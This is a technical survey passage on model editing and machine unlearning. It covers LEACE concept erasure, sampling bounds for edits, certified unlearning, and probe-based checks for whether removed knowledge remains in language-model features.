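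Someone using a closed-form editor can check for entangled keys before changing any weights by computing the cosines between the projected keys of planned and earlier edits. If two keys are nearly parallel but their facts need different answers, the edit is likely to fail for at least one of them, even if it leaves every preserved key untouched.

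## Guarantees that need less than collapse

Some proofs about edits hold regardless of how widely a model's features spread or what the angles between its classes are, but they guarantee less than POUR's theorem. The proofs that assume the least cover only one linear step of the model. Proofs that cover a whole network have so far been useful only for very small networks or for small trained parts of larger ones.

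### Erasing a concept with LEACE

The concept-erasure formula that Belrose and colleagues introduced in *LEACE* needs only a label for each example and the mean and covariance of the features. Take a concept with two groups, such as female and male subjects. Let $\mu$ be the overall mean, $\Sigma$ the covariance of all the features, and $\delta$ the difference between the two group means. With two groups, the formula simplifies to

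$$r(x)=x-f(x)\,\delta,\qquad f(x)=\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}.$$

The number $f(x)$ measures how far $x$ lies toward one group. It differs by exactly 1 between the two group means, so the formula moves the means closer together by $\delta$, and they coincide.

Equal group means are exactly what it takes to defeat linear predictors. The theorem states that no linear predictor (a weighted sum of the features plus a constant) has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, if and only if the group means are equal. Convex losses include squared error and the logistic loss. The proof has two directions:

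- If the means are equal, a linear score has the same average in both groups. With a convex loss, replacing the varying scores in a group by their average never increases the expected loss. Since both groups have the same average, the replacement is a constant guess.
- If the means differ, a linear regression of the label on the features has a nonzero slope, and its squared error is lower than that of any constant.

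Many maps make the means equal. LEACE is the linear map (plus a constant) that does so with the smallest average squared change to the features. Here are four equally common points, with group means at (1, 1) and (−1, −1):

| Group | Point | After LEACE | After removing the direction (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| A | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| B | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
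| B | (−1, −2) | (0, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) |

Both edits make the groups indistinguishable. The ordinary projection moves the points by an average squared distance of 2.5, and LEACE moves them by 2. LEACE moves them less because it uses the covariance, which shows that the first coordinate alone identifies the group, so it can leave the remaining variation unchanged.

In an exactly collapsed network with balanced classes, LEACE applied to the concept "belongs to class $u$" gives the same projection as POUR. The covariance of a simplex is the same in every direction it spans, so $\Sigma^{-1}$ does not change the direction of $\delta$, which points along the mean of class $u$. Without collapse, the two projections differ, and only LEACE's guarantee still holds.

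LEACE can also be a weight edit. If the next step is linear, as the output matrix is, an editor can replace each head row $w_i$ by

$$w_i-\frac{w_i^\top\delta}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

and add a constant to its logit. Each logit then has the same average in both groups. The probabilities need not, because the softmax is nonlinear.

### What LEACE leaves in place

The theorem concerns convex losses, which do not include accuracy. Suppose one group has the values −1, −1 and 2, and the other has 1, 1 and −2. Both groups have a mean of zero, but guessing the group from a value's sign is correct for four of the six values.

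Nonlinear predictors can do much better. If the two points of group B in the table are moved to (−1, 2) and (−1, −4), LEACE sends group A to (0, ±1) and group B to (0, ±3). The group means are equal, but checking whether the second coordinate exceeds 2 in absolute value identifies the group of every point.

The same thing happens in trained networks. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* applied LEACE to the features of four image encoders, using 85 pairs of facial attributes, and measured how often a classifier ranked a random image with the erased attribute above one without it. Guessing gives 50%. A linear probe scored exactly 50% on the data used to fit LEACE and 54–55% on new images, where a small MLP scored 86–90%.

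To prevent nonlinear as well as linear predictors from recovering a concept, the edited features must be statistically independent of it. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train one network to produce such features and a second to reconstruct the original features from the edited ones and the concept label. They prove that independence together with perfect reconstruction removes the concept and keeps everything else. The proof assumes that everything else is independent of the concept, and training may not achieve either independence or perfect reconstruction. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) obtains stronger erasure by keeping fewer dimensions, but this discards more information.

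Two apparent shortcuts fail. Shrinking the concept's direction without deleting it doesn't change what a linear predictor can learn, because a newly fitted predictor can enlarge its weights to compensate, as *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) shows. Using each example's true label to decide how far to move it can make the groups easier to tell apart. Suppose one group has the values 0 and 2, and the other has 0, 2 and 4. Subtracting 1 from every value in the second group makes the means equal, but it also makes all of that group's values odd while the first group's stay even, so each value now reveals its group. EleutherAI's *oracle leace*, an extension that uses true labels, comes with a warning about this effect.

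LEACE's guarantee also covers only the layer where the editor applies it. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of each galaxy's spatial extent after the first block of a transformer. A newly fitted linear probe's $R^2$ on held-out galaxies fell from 0.903 to about zero. After the attention step of the second block, a probe reached 0.909, compared with 0.912 in the unedited model. The information had survived in a form that the first probe could not detect, and the attention step made it linearly decodable again. *LEACE* addresses this with concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer in turn, and applies it to Pythia and LLaMA language models. This gives a guarantee at each layer, but only against linear predictors.

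On new text, the group means will differ slightly because the editor estimated them from a sample. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* shows that, if the concept was strongly present before the edit, the squared distance left between the means scales with $d/n$ for $d$ dimensions and $n$ examples. Distance is measured in units of the features' standard deviation in each direction. For two groups of equal size and independent examples, the constant is about 4. With 4,096 dimensions and 100,000 examples, the squared distance is about 0.16, so the means are 0.4 standard deviations apart. If the features are roughly Gaussian, a linear score along the direction between the means would correctly rank a random pair, one from each group, 61% of the time. A million examples would reduce this to 54%.

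Finally, LEACE can damage abilities that the editor wants to keep. Suppose 80% of the women in a set of biographies are nurses and 20% are surgeons, with the proportions reversed for men. A linear score that separates nurses from surgeons must then have different averages for women and men, unless it also differs by gender within each profession. LEACE makes the averages equal, so the score must either stop separating the professions or differ by gender within them. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves this for any two associated yes-or-no labels.

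Its test used chest X-rays, where patients with a chest tube usually have a collapsed lung. Erasing the presence of a tube with LEACE lowered a linear classifier's ranking score for collapsed lungs from 91% to 73%. A variant that equalizes the means only among patients with the same diagnosis kept the score at 87%. Within a diagnosis, tube detection fell from 87% to 77% after either edit. An editor who knows which ability has to survive can therefore do better than plain LEACE, but has to label every example for both that ability and the concept being erased.

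### Checking each prediction

An edit that minimizes the average change across inputs can still change the output for a particular input a lot. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) found that a least-squares formula for image generators noticeably degraded unrelated concepts, even though the formula included a term to preserve them. For edits to the final features, the shift formula from POUR's projection can be used to check individual predictions.

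After an editor removes the unit direction $\hat w$ from the final feature $h$, the model still prefers token $i$ to token $j$ exactly when the old margin exceeds the shift:

$$(w_i-w_j)\cdot h>\big((w_i-w_j)\cdot\hat w\big)(\hat w\cdot h).$$

If token $i$ was the top choice and the inequality holds against every other retained token, $i$ remains the top choice, provided the editor also deletes the removed token's row. The same check works for LEACE at the last layer, with $\big((w_i-w_j)\cdot\delta\big)f(h)$ on the right-hand side.

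We can bound the right-hand side for every possible text. Llama models rescale the final hidden state to length $\sqrt d$ and then multiply each coordinate by a learned factor, which we can absorb into the head rows before the edit. With $d=4{,}096$, the component $\hat w\cdot h$ is at most 64. If the head rows were 128,000 random directions of length 1, their overlaps with $\hat w$ would range from about −0.07 to 0.07. No margin could then change by more than about 9 logits, so any token that led by more than that would remain the top choice on any text. This bound is too loose to be of much use, because 9 logits is a very large lead and a single retained token with an overlap of 0.5 would raise the requirement above 30.

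A sample gives a more useful one. Run the check on $n$ independent held-out contexts, and suppose that no top choice changes. If the true failure rate were $p$, the probability of seeing no failures would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

$$p\le 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

For $n=10{,}000$, the bound is 0.03%. One failure in 10,000 would raise it to 0.047%, and ten failures to 0.17%.

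The bound requires independent contexts, and contexts from the same document are not independent. If 10,000 contexts come from only 100 documents, a safe approach is to use one from each, which raises the bound to 3%. The bound also requires the editor to choose the edit before looking at the sample. Choosing the best of 20 candidate edits on the same 10,000 contexts doubles the bound to 0.06%, because each candidate then has to pass at the 0.25% significance level.

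The bound applies to an average over the kind of text sampled, and an average can hide a small group of contexts where the edit always fails. Suppose the removed token is a serious candidate in one context in 10,000, and the edit ruins the prediction in every one of them. A sample of 10,000 would miss all of these contexts 37% of the time, and the edit would pass. To cover them, the editor needs a second sample drawn only from contexts where the removed token ranked near the top. Neither sample covers text from a different distribution, such as another language.

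Long answers need a separate test too. A failure rate of 0.03% per token allows up to a 30% chance of at least one changed token in 1,000. After the first change, the model continues from text it would not otherwise have written, so the remaining contexts may not resemble the sample. Sampling whole answers, and counting an answer as a failure if any token changes, directly bounds the failure rate for whole answers.

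The inequality does not apply to an edit in a lower layer, because the layers above respond nonlinearly to the change. The sampling bound still applies if the editor runs both models and compares their choices.

### Certified unlearning by adding noise

Certified unlearning offers a guarantee about a whole network, for a different job. It removes the influence of particular training examples, with a proof that the result resembles a model that never saw them. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, use a standard definition borrowed from differential privacy, a framework for limiting what a computation reveals about any one record. Let $U$ be the weights after unlearning and $A$ the weights that some procedure produces without ever using the forgotten examples. Both are random. Unlearning is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-certified, where $\delta$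 is now a small probability, if for any set $O$ of possible weights

$$\Pr[U\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A\in O]+\delta,$$

and the same holds with $U$ and $A$ exchanged. In their experiments, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, so no outcome is more than about 2.7 times as likely under one procedure as under the other, apart from a probability of one in 100,000.

Their method first scales the weights down, if necessary, to a length of at most $C_0$. It then fine-tunes on the retained data for $T$ steps of size $\gamma$, limits each gradient to length $C_1$, and adds Gaussian noise to every weight at every step. The guarantee holds if the noise has variance

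$$\sigma^2=\frac{9\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2T}\,(C_0+C_1\gamma T)^2 .$$

The limits on length keep a model trained on the forgotten data within a known distance of one trained without it, and the noise hides a difference of that size. The proof requires no assumptions about the loss or the network's architecture, so in principle it applies to transformers.

In practice, the noise becomes overwhelming as the network grows. In one run on CIFAR-10, Koloskova and colleagues limited the starting weights to a length of 20 and used noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. The run also used weight decay, for which they prove a separate formula. Across the network's 20,000 weights, the noise at each step has a length of about 35; across 7 billion weights, it would be about 21,000. Even the small network's accuracy dropped to almost zero, although ordinary fine-tuning quickly restored it. The method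 needed 23 passes over the data to reach 50% accuracy, compared with 30 for retraining from scratch.

The method is more practical for a small head on top of a frozen network. Koloskova and colleagues trained a three-layer head on features from a public image network and unlearned examples from the head alone. The certificate covers the whole model because the frozen part was not trained on the private data. The head reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 9 passes, about 10% faster than retraining. A developer could do the same with a classifier on top of a frozen language model, as long as the language model was not trained on the texts to be forgotten.

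Work from 2026 points to the same setting. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) adjusts the noise to the example being removed, which preserves more accuracy. For noisy training, it obtains a full certificate only for ridge regression, which it tests as a linear head on frozen features. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (2026) deals with the difference between exact numbers in a proof and rounded numbers in a released model. Rounding also matters for closed-form edits. Rounding to bfloat16, the 16-bit format common for language models, can change a weight by up to 0.4%, so an edit that satisfies its equation exactly when computed may not do so once saved.

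The surveys are pessimistic about formal guarantees for large language models. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes such guarantees as elusive in large networks, and *SoK* (2026) treats extending them to large deep models as a barrier not yet overcome. A developer can make exact unlearning possible by training on separate portions of the data and keeping intermediate copies of the model, so that only part of the training has to be repeated, but *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) judges the overhead prohibitive for large language models.

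Even a certificate for a full-sized model would not guarantee that a fact edit worked. Thousands of documents may say that the Space Needle is in Seattle, and a model trained without one of them would still learn it from the others. Training with differential privacy doesn't solve this either. If it guarantees $\varepsilon=0.1$ for each document, the guarantee for 100 documents together is only $\varepsilon=10$, which allows probabilities to differ by up to a factor of about 22,000.

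### A proof for two-layer networks

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025) use no noise but make much stronger assumptions in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training step to raise the loss on the example to be forgotten. It is a common unlearning method but usually has no guarantee.

The idea is easiest to see for a linear classifier with weights $w$. After long training on $m$ examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i=\pm1$, the weights approach a weighted sum of the examples:

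$$w=\sum_{i=1}^m\lambda_i\,y_i\,x_i .$$

The gradient of the loss on example $l$ points along $x_l$, so one ascent step of the right size subtracts exactly $\lambda_l y_l x_l$ from the weights, leaving a weighted sum of the retained examples. The step changes the score of another example $x_t$ by $\lambda_l\,|x_l\cdot x_t|$ in magnitude, which is small if the two examples are nearly perpendicular.

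For a two-layer network with $n$ neurons, the step can also switch neurons on or off, which complicates the proof. Melamed and colleagues assume that every example has a squared length between 0.9 and 1.1, and that the inner product of any two is at most $\epsilon/(4mn)$ in absolute value, with $\epsilon\le0.01$. The unlearned weights then have a cosine similarity of at least $1-82\epsilon/m$ with weights that nearly satisfy the conditions training would reach on the retained data alone. A retrained network must also nearly satisfy those conditions, but several different networks can do so, and the theorem does not guarantee that the unlearned network matches the retrained one.

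With 10 examples and 100 neurons, the theorem requires inner products of at most 0.0000025. Random vectors typically have inner products this small only in about 160 billion dimensions. The paper's experiment used 10 points in 1,000 dimensions, where random points would exceed the theorem's limit by a factor of more than 100. The theorem's step size still worked well, so the result probably holds more widely than the proof shows.

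A transformer is much further from these assumptions. The theorem covers two classes and a network without attention, whose output weights stay fixed at their random starting values. It also requires training to continue until the network fits every example, but ambiguous contexts prevent this. Most importantly, it replaces collapse with another geometric condition. The training examples must be almost perpendicular to each other, and sentences about the same subject are not. Melamed and colleagues leave deeper networks as an open problem.

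The table runs roughly from the weakest assumptions to the strongest, with AlphaEdit's and POUR's proofs included for comparison.

| Guarantee | Assumption | How to test it | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A given top choice survives (margin check) | The edited features go straight into a linear head | Compute the inequality for every retained token | That context only |
| Top choices change at a rate of at most about $3/n$ | $n$ independent contexts from the text the model will meet, with no failures | Sample by document, after fixing the edit | An average over that kind of text |
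| No linear predictor beats a constant guess about the concept (LEACE) | Equal group means | Compare the means and fit new linear probes on held-out text | One layer; linear predictors; convex losses |
| Preserved keys keep their outputs (AlphaEdit) | Those keys have no component in the edited directions | Measure leakage on new keys | One matrix |
| The model resembles one that never saw certain examples (noisy fine-tuning) | Limits on weights and gradients, and enough noise | Audit the procedure, since the finished weights cannot reveal it | Training examples, not facts; practical for small networks and heads |
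| One ascent step nearly satisfies the conditions for retraining | Two layers, nearly perpendicular examples, very long training | Compute inner products between examples and check the fit to the training data | Small two-class networks |
| The nearest-mean rule stays optimal, and removed-class inputs give even predictions (POUR) | Neural collapse, balanced classes and round, equal spread | Measure NC1 to NC3 on held-out data, and compare class sizes and spreads | The last layer of a collapsed classifier |

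## Checking the model after the edit

Language models rarely meet the assumptions of these proofs exactly, so an editor has to test the edited model. The five checks below are ordered roughly from least to most work, and a failure on any of them points to an assumption that did not hold.

| Check | What to measure | Assumption that has probably failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Target behavior | Whether the model has stopped predicting the removed class, or gives the new fact | For a class, equal negative cosines between its row and the others; for a fact, a new key with enough room outside the preserved keys |
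| 2. Nearest neighbors | Answers about the classes, facts or topics most similar to the target | Equal angles between classes, or distinct keys for distinct subjects |
| 3. Unrelated ability | General knowledge, fluency and prediction error on ordinary text | Edited directions that other text does not use |
| 4. Other phrasings | The target in new wordings, contexts, languages and question formats | One key for the subject in every sentence, and no other source of the old answer |
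| 5. Representation | Whether a new classifier can find the removed information in the features | Head rows that stay aligned with the features, so that a change in one reflects a change in the other |

In the first four checks, the editor compares the edited model with the unedited one, and in the fifth, with a model that never learned the removed material. The fifth check is necessary when removing private or dangerous information, but an editor who only wants to update a fact may be able to skip it.

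### Neighbors and unrelated abilities

A broad test of ability can miss damage to knowledge closely related to the edit's target. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) tested methods for removing 18 topics, such as Harry Potter and World War II, from two language models. One method, RMU, fine-tunes a model so that its hidden states on the unwanted topic move toward random vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B, RMU lowered the average MMLU score only from 65.0% to 62.2%, but accuracy on open-ended questions about similar topics, such as other fantasy novels, fell from 79.3% to 44.9%.

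The neighbors to test are those whose head rows or keys overlap most with the target's. A test on unrelated text can establish a lower failure rate when it uses more independent contexts. Both checks need repeating as edits accumulate.

### Edits that revert

After a fact edit, a model can pass the usual tests and still give the old answer in some contexts. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. They edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct with several methods and tested the edits in three kinds of context. With AlphaEdit, every edit worked on the original question, and 84–92% carried over to rephrased questions. Yet the model gave the old answer in 73%, 68% and 35% of test cases in the three contexts. With MEMIT, it did so in 53%, 40% and 37%. These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use, because Xie and colleagues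 built the test from cases where they had already seen an edit revert.

They traced the reversions mainly to attention in the later layers, where certain heads added information about the old answer at the last position in the text. AlphaEdit and MEMIT change MLPs in earlier layers, not those heads. AlphaEdit's equation can therefore hold exactly at the edited matrix while the old answer still reaches the output through the heads.

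The measured effect of an edit also depends on the question format. In Gemma-2-2B, Suslik and colleagues found that RMU reduced accuracy on open-ended questions about the removed topic from 52.3% to 7.3%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only from 73.3% to 43.4%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model could still often recognize answers that it could rarely produce.

### When the head no longer matches the features

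Gao and colleagues explain how a classifier can stop predicting a class without losing any information about it. They start from a collapsed network, hold the class means fixed, and adjust only the head. The training objective, NegGrad, raises the loss on the removed class $u$ and lowers it on the others, with weight decay. They prove that the resulting head rows are, up to scale,

$$w_u=-\mu_u,\qquad w_i=\alpha\mu_i+\beta\mu_u\quad (i\ne u),$$

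where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ lie between 0 and 1. The removed class's row now points directly away from its class mean, and the retained rows tilt slightly toward that mean.

In the four-class simplex, with $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.2$ for illustration, the logits are:

| Input | Class 1 (removed) | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ | −1 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| $v_2$ | 0.33 | 0.83 | −0.37 | −0.37 |

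The network still recognizes class 2 and never labels a class 1 image as class 1. But the features have not changed, so the original head would still classify every image correctly. Gao and colleagues call this feature-classifier misalignment, which amounts to NC3 failing only for the removed class.

To test whether changing the head is enough in practice, one experiment froze the features of trained image classifiers and applied seven removal methods to the head only. With one CIFAR-10 class removed, every method brought accuracy on that class to 0.01% or less. Accuracy on the other classes was between 93.1% and 94.5%, compared with 94.0% before. Results on CIFAR-100 were mostly similar to those from fine-tuning the whole network. The exceptions included a test on removing three CIFAR-10 classes, where the classifier still recognized 68% of the images from those classes after one of the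 methods was applied.

Fine-tuning the whole network often did little more to the features. Random Label, for example, trains the network on images of the removed class with randomly chosen wrong labels. On CIFAR-10 it reduced accuracy on the removed class to 0%. Gao and colleagues then froze the features and trained a linear probe on images of all ten classes. The probe recognized 92.5% of test images from the removed class, close to the 94.0% reached with the original network's features. The head rows of the retained classes had stayed close to their class means, while the removed class's row had moved away from its class mean.

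### The retraining control

A probe accuracy of 92.5% is less of a failure than it seems, because a probe scores well above zero even on a network that never saw the removed class. Gao and colleagues trained such networks from scratch and probed them in the same way. The probe recognized 77% of the removed class's images on CIFAR-10 and 85% on CIFAR-100. Features that a network learns from cats and horses also help to distinguish dogs.

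The table gives the probe's accuracy, in percent, on the one class the researchers removed. NegGrad+ trains the whole network on an objective like NegGrad's. SCRUB trains a copy of the original network to agree with it on retained classes and disagree with it on the removed one. UNSIR damages the network with specially trained noise, then repairs it by training on retained images.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
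|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 75.0 | 60.8 |
| Retrained without the class | 77.4 | 85.2 | 46.4 |
| Random Label | 92.5 | 79.0 | 58.0 |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1 | 67.2 | 58.0 |
| SCRUB | 74.8 | 72.4 | 56.0 |
| UNSIR | 85.3 | 73.6 | 61.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the probe scored 15 points higher on the removed class after Random Label than after retraining, which is evidence of incomplete removal. On CIFAR-100, Random Label's score of 79.0% was below the retrained network's, so the probe provides no such evidence there. The case against the methods was much stronger when Gao and colleagues removed several classes at once, because all seven methods left the classes easier to recover than retraining did on all three datasets. With ten CIFAR-100 classes removed, the probe scored 72.1% after Random Label and 60.9% after retraining. Each group of ten consisted of two whole families of related classes, so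 the retrained network probably had fewer similar images from which to learn useful features.

On CIFAR-100, a class was oddly easier to recognize in a network that had never seen it than in the original network. One possible reason is that the probe assigns too many images to the unfamiliar class. In the CIFAR-10 network retrained without one class, accuracy on the retained classes was 94.7% with the network's own head and 90.5% with the probe, which would fit this explanation. An editor should therefore also report the probe's accuracy on retained classes.

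The control also depends on what the network learned beforehand. Gao and colleagues repeated the test with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, a large image collection. The probe recognized 97.7% of the images in one CIFAR-10 class when the model was fine-tuned without that class, and 98.2% when it was fine-tuned on all ten. With such a small gap, the probe can barely tell whether a class has been removed. Large language models also start from broad pretraining, so probes for general categories may have the same problem.

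Retraining several times shows how much the control varies by chance. Yong and colleagues compared edited networks with a range set by ten retrained ones, and checked the method by testing an eleventh retrained network. It showed no sign of differing from the other ten on five of the six measures, and the sixth was inconclusive. Networks edited with any of five removal methods designed to change outputs fell outside the range on all six.

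An edited network can fall outside the range by changing too much as well as too little. One method, Amnesiac, reduced accuracy on the removed class to zero and kept 97.9% on the rest. But it moved the features for the removed class further from those of the retrained networks, lowering their similarity from 0.58 in the original network to 0.09.

### Tying the head to the class means

Gao and colleagues propose a way to keep the head from drifting away from the features. Their class-mean classifier sets each head row to the centered mean of its class, scaled to length 1. The editor freezes this head, fine-tunes the layers below it with an existing removal method, and recomputes the head after each pass over the data. The removal method can then reduce accuracy on the removed class only by changing the features.

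The table shows accuracy on one removed class, first from the network's own head and then from a new linear probe:

| Method with class-mean head | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Label | 80.7 / 85.7 | 55.6 / 59.2 | 22.4 / 32.8 |
| NegGrad+ | 54.5 / 68.0 | 41.0 / 55.2 | 22.0 / 41.2 |
| SCRUB | 33.8 / 60.7 | 40.6 / 55.6 | 27.2 / 36.8 |
| UNSIR | 12.9 / 31.2 | 21.0 / 35.2 | 14.0 / 26.8 |

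The remedy usually makes the class harder to recover, but most of these networks now fail the first check. After Random Label, for example, the CIFAR-10 network still recognizes 80.7% of the images it was supposed to forget. UNSIR comes closest to passing both checks, but it lowers accuracy on the retained classes by about two points on the CIFAR datasets and four on Tiny ImageNet, compared with the original network.

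Gao and colleagues write that the class-mean versions consistently score below retraining on the probe, but their own results contradict this. On CIFAR-10, Random Label scored 85.7%, above the retrained network's 77.4%. Only UNSIR scored below retraining in all six settings they tested. A score far below the retrained network's, such as 31% against 77%, isn't clearly a success either, because it is also a mismatch if the goal is to match a network that never saw the class.

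### Information left in language models

The gap between outputs and features can exist without neural collapse. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove this for a language model's last layer. Suppose that moving a feature one unit along a direction $v$ changes every logit by the same amount, to within $\varepsilon$. The softmax cancels the common change, so the output hardly responds. Let $\mu_S$ be the average position along $v$ of features that carry sensitive content $S$, and let the remaining variation along $v$ be Gaussian noise with variance $\tau^2$, independent of $S$ and the context. Then the information about $S$ in the output, beyond what the context already reveals, is at most

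$$\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S),$$

while the information in the features depends on $\mu_S$ and $\tau$ but not on the head. For example, if $\mu_S$ is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3, $\tau=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the output reveals at most 0.0009 nats and the features contain at least 1.15.

Projecting a token's row out of the output matrix is the extreme case, with $\varepsilon=0$ along that row.

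Reisizadeh and colleagues then used three standard benchmarks to examine models after several removal methods. They found that hidden states often still contained information that no longer appeared in the outputs. They compared the edited models mainly with the originals, which shows how much information the edit removed. Running the same probes on models retrained without the material would show how much of the remaining information a model could have without ever learning it.

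Retraining a large language model for this purpose is usually too expensive. If the unwanted material entered during fine-tuning, the developer can repeat just the fine-tuning, leaving that material out. Otherwise, comparing carefully matched texts can rule out some false positives. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) tests for memorized text by comparing a license the model has memorized with an unmemorized paraphrase of the same length and style. A linear probe could still tell any single pair apart by its wording, so the probe has to work on passages it was not trained on. The paper reports that a signal of memorization remained in the hidden states after every behavioral removal method tested, including weight editing.

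*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) trains a linear probe to tell whether a text belonged to the removed data. If the removed texts differ in topic from the others, the probe could succeed by detecting topic alone.

### Removing a topic from the weights

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, applied most of these checks to PISCES, their method for removing a whole topic. PISCES edits the MLP output matrix $W$. Since $Wk$ is a sum of $W$'s columns, each weighted by one entry of the key, removing a topic from the columns should keep the layer from writing it. The method has three steps:

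1. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained beforehand to express vectors as combinations of a few recognizable components, splits each column into such components.
2. The editor multiplies each component by the output matrix to see which tokens it favors, and selects components whose tokens belong to the topic.
3. In columns where a selected component is strong, the editor replaces its strength with a negative number and rebuilds the column.

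This requires the autoencoder to have a clean component for the topic, but does not require classes to collapse or have equal angles. Results were worse for topics such as uranium that lacked such a component. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also note that the second step is less reliable in early layers, which fits the evidence that hidden states there do not yet align with the output matrix.

They removed 11 topics from two models. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B as a percentage of the unedited model's score. The last column shows accuracy on the removed topic after further training on related text that did not contain the answers.

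| Method | Removed topic | Similar topics | MMLU | Instructions and coherence | Removed topic after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 88.5 | 100.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 80.9 | 102.3 |
| RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 93.2 |
| PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 65.4 |

MEMIT and AlphaEdit did poorly, perhaps because they change one fact at a time and a topic involves many facts. RMU and PISCES score almost the same on the first four measures and differ clearly only after further training. RMU did less damage to similar topics here than in the tests by Suslik and colleagues, who had tuned it on multiple-choice questions.

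On Gemma-2-2B, PISCES left 14.3% of the original accuracy on the removed topic, 84.1% on similar topics and 97.2% on MMLU. After further training, accuracy on the removed topic rose to 51.5%. With MEMIT it reached a similar 52.1%, but MEMIT had halved the coherence score and cut MMLU by 43%. A badly damaged model can appear to resist relearning, which is another reason to check general ability first.

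Even with PISCES, much of the removed knowledge returned, possibly because the model also stores knowledge outside its MLPs. When Suslik and colleagues also edited the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, Llama's accuracy after RMU and further training fell from 70% to 47%. They left PISCES out of their main comparison because it mainly suppresses open-ended answers and did poorly on multiple-choice questions. PISCES's 7.7% therefore measures how often the model produces the right answer, and may understate how much the model still knows.
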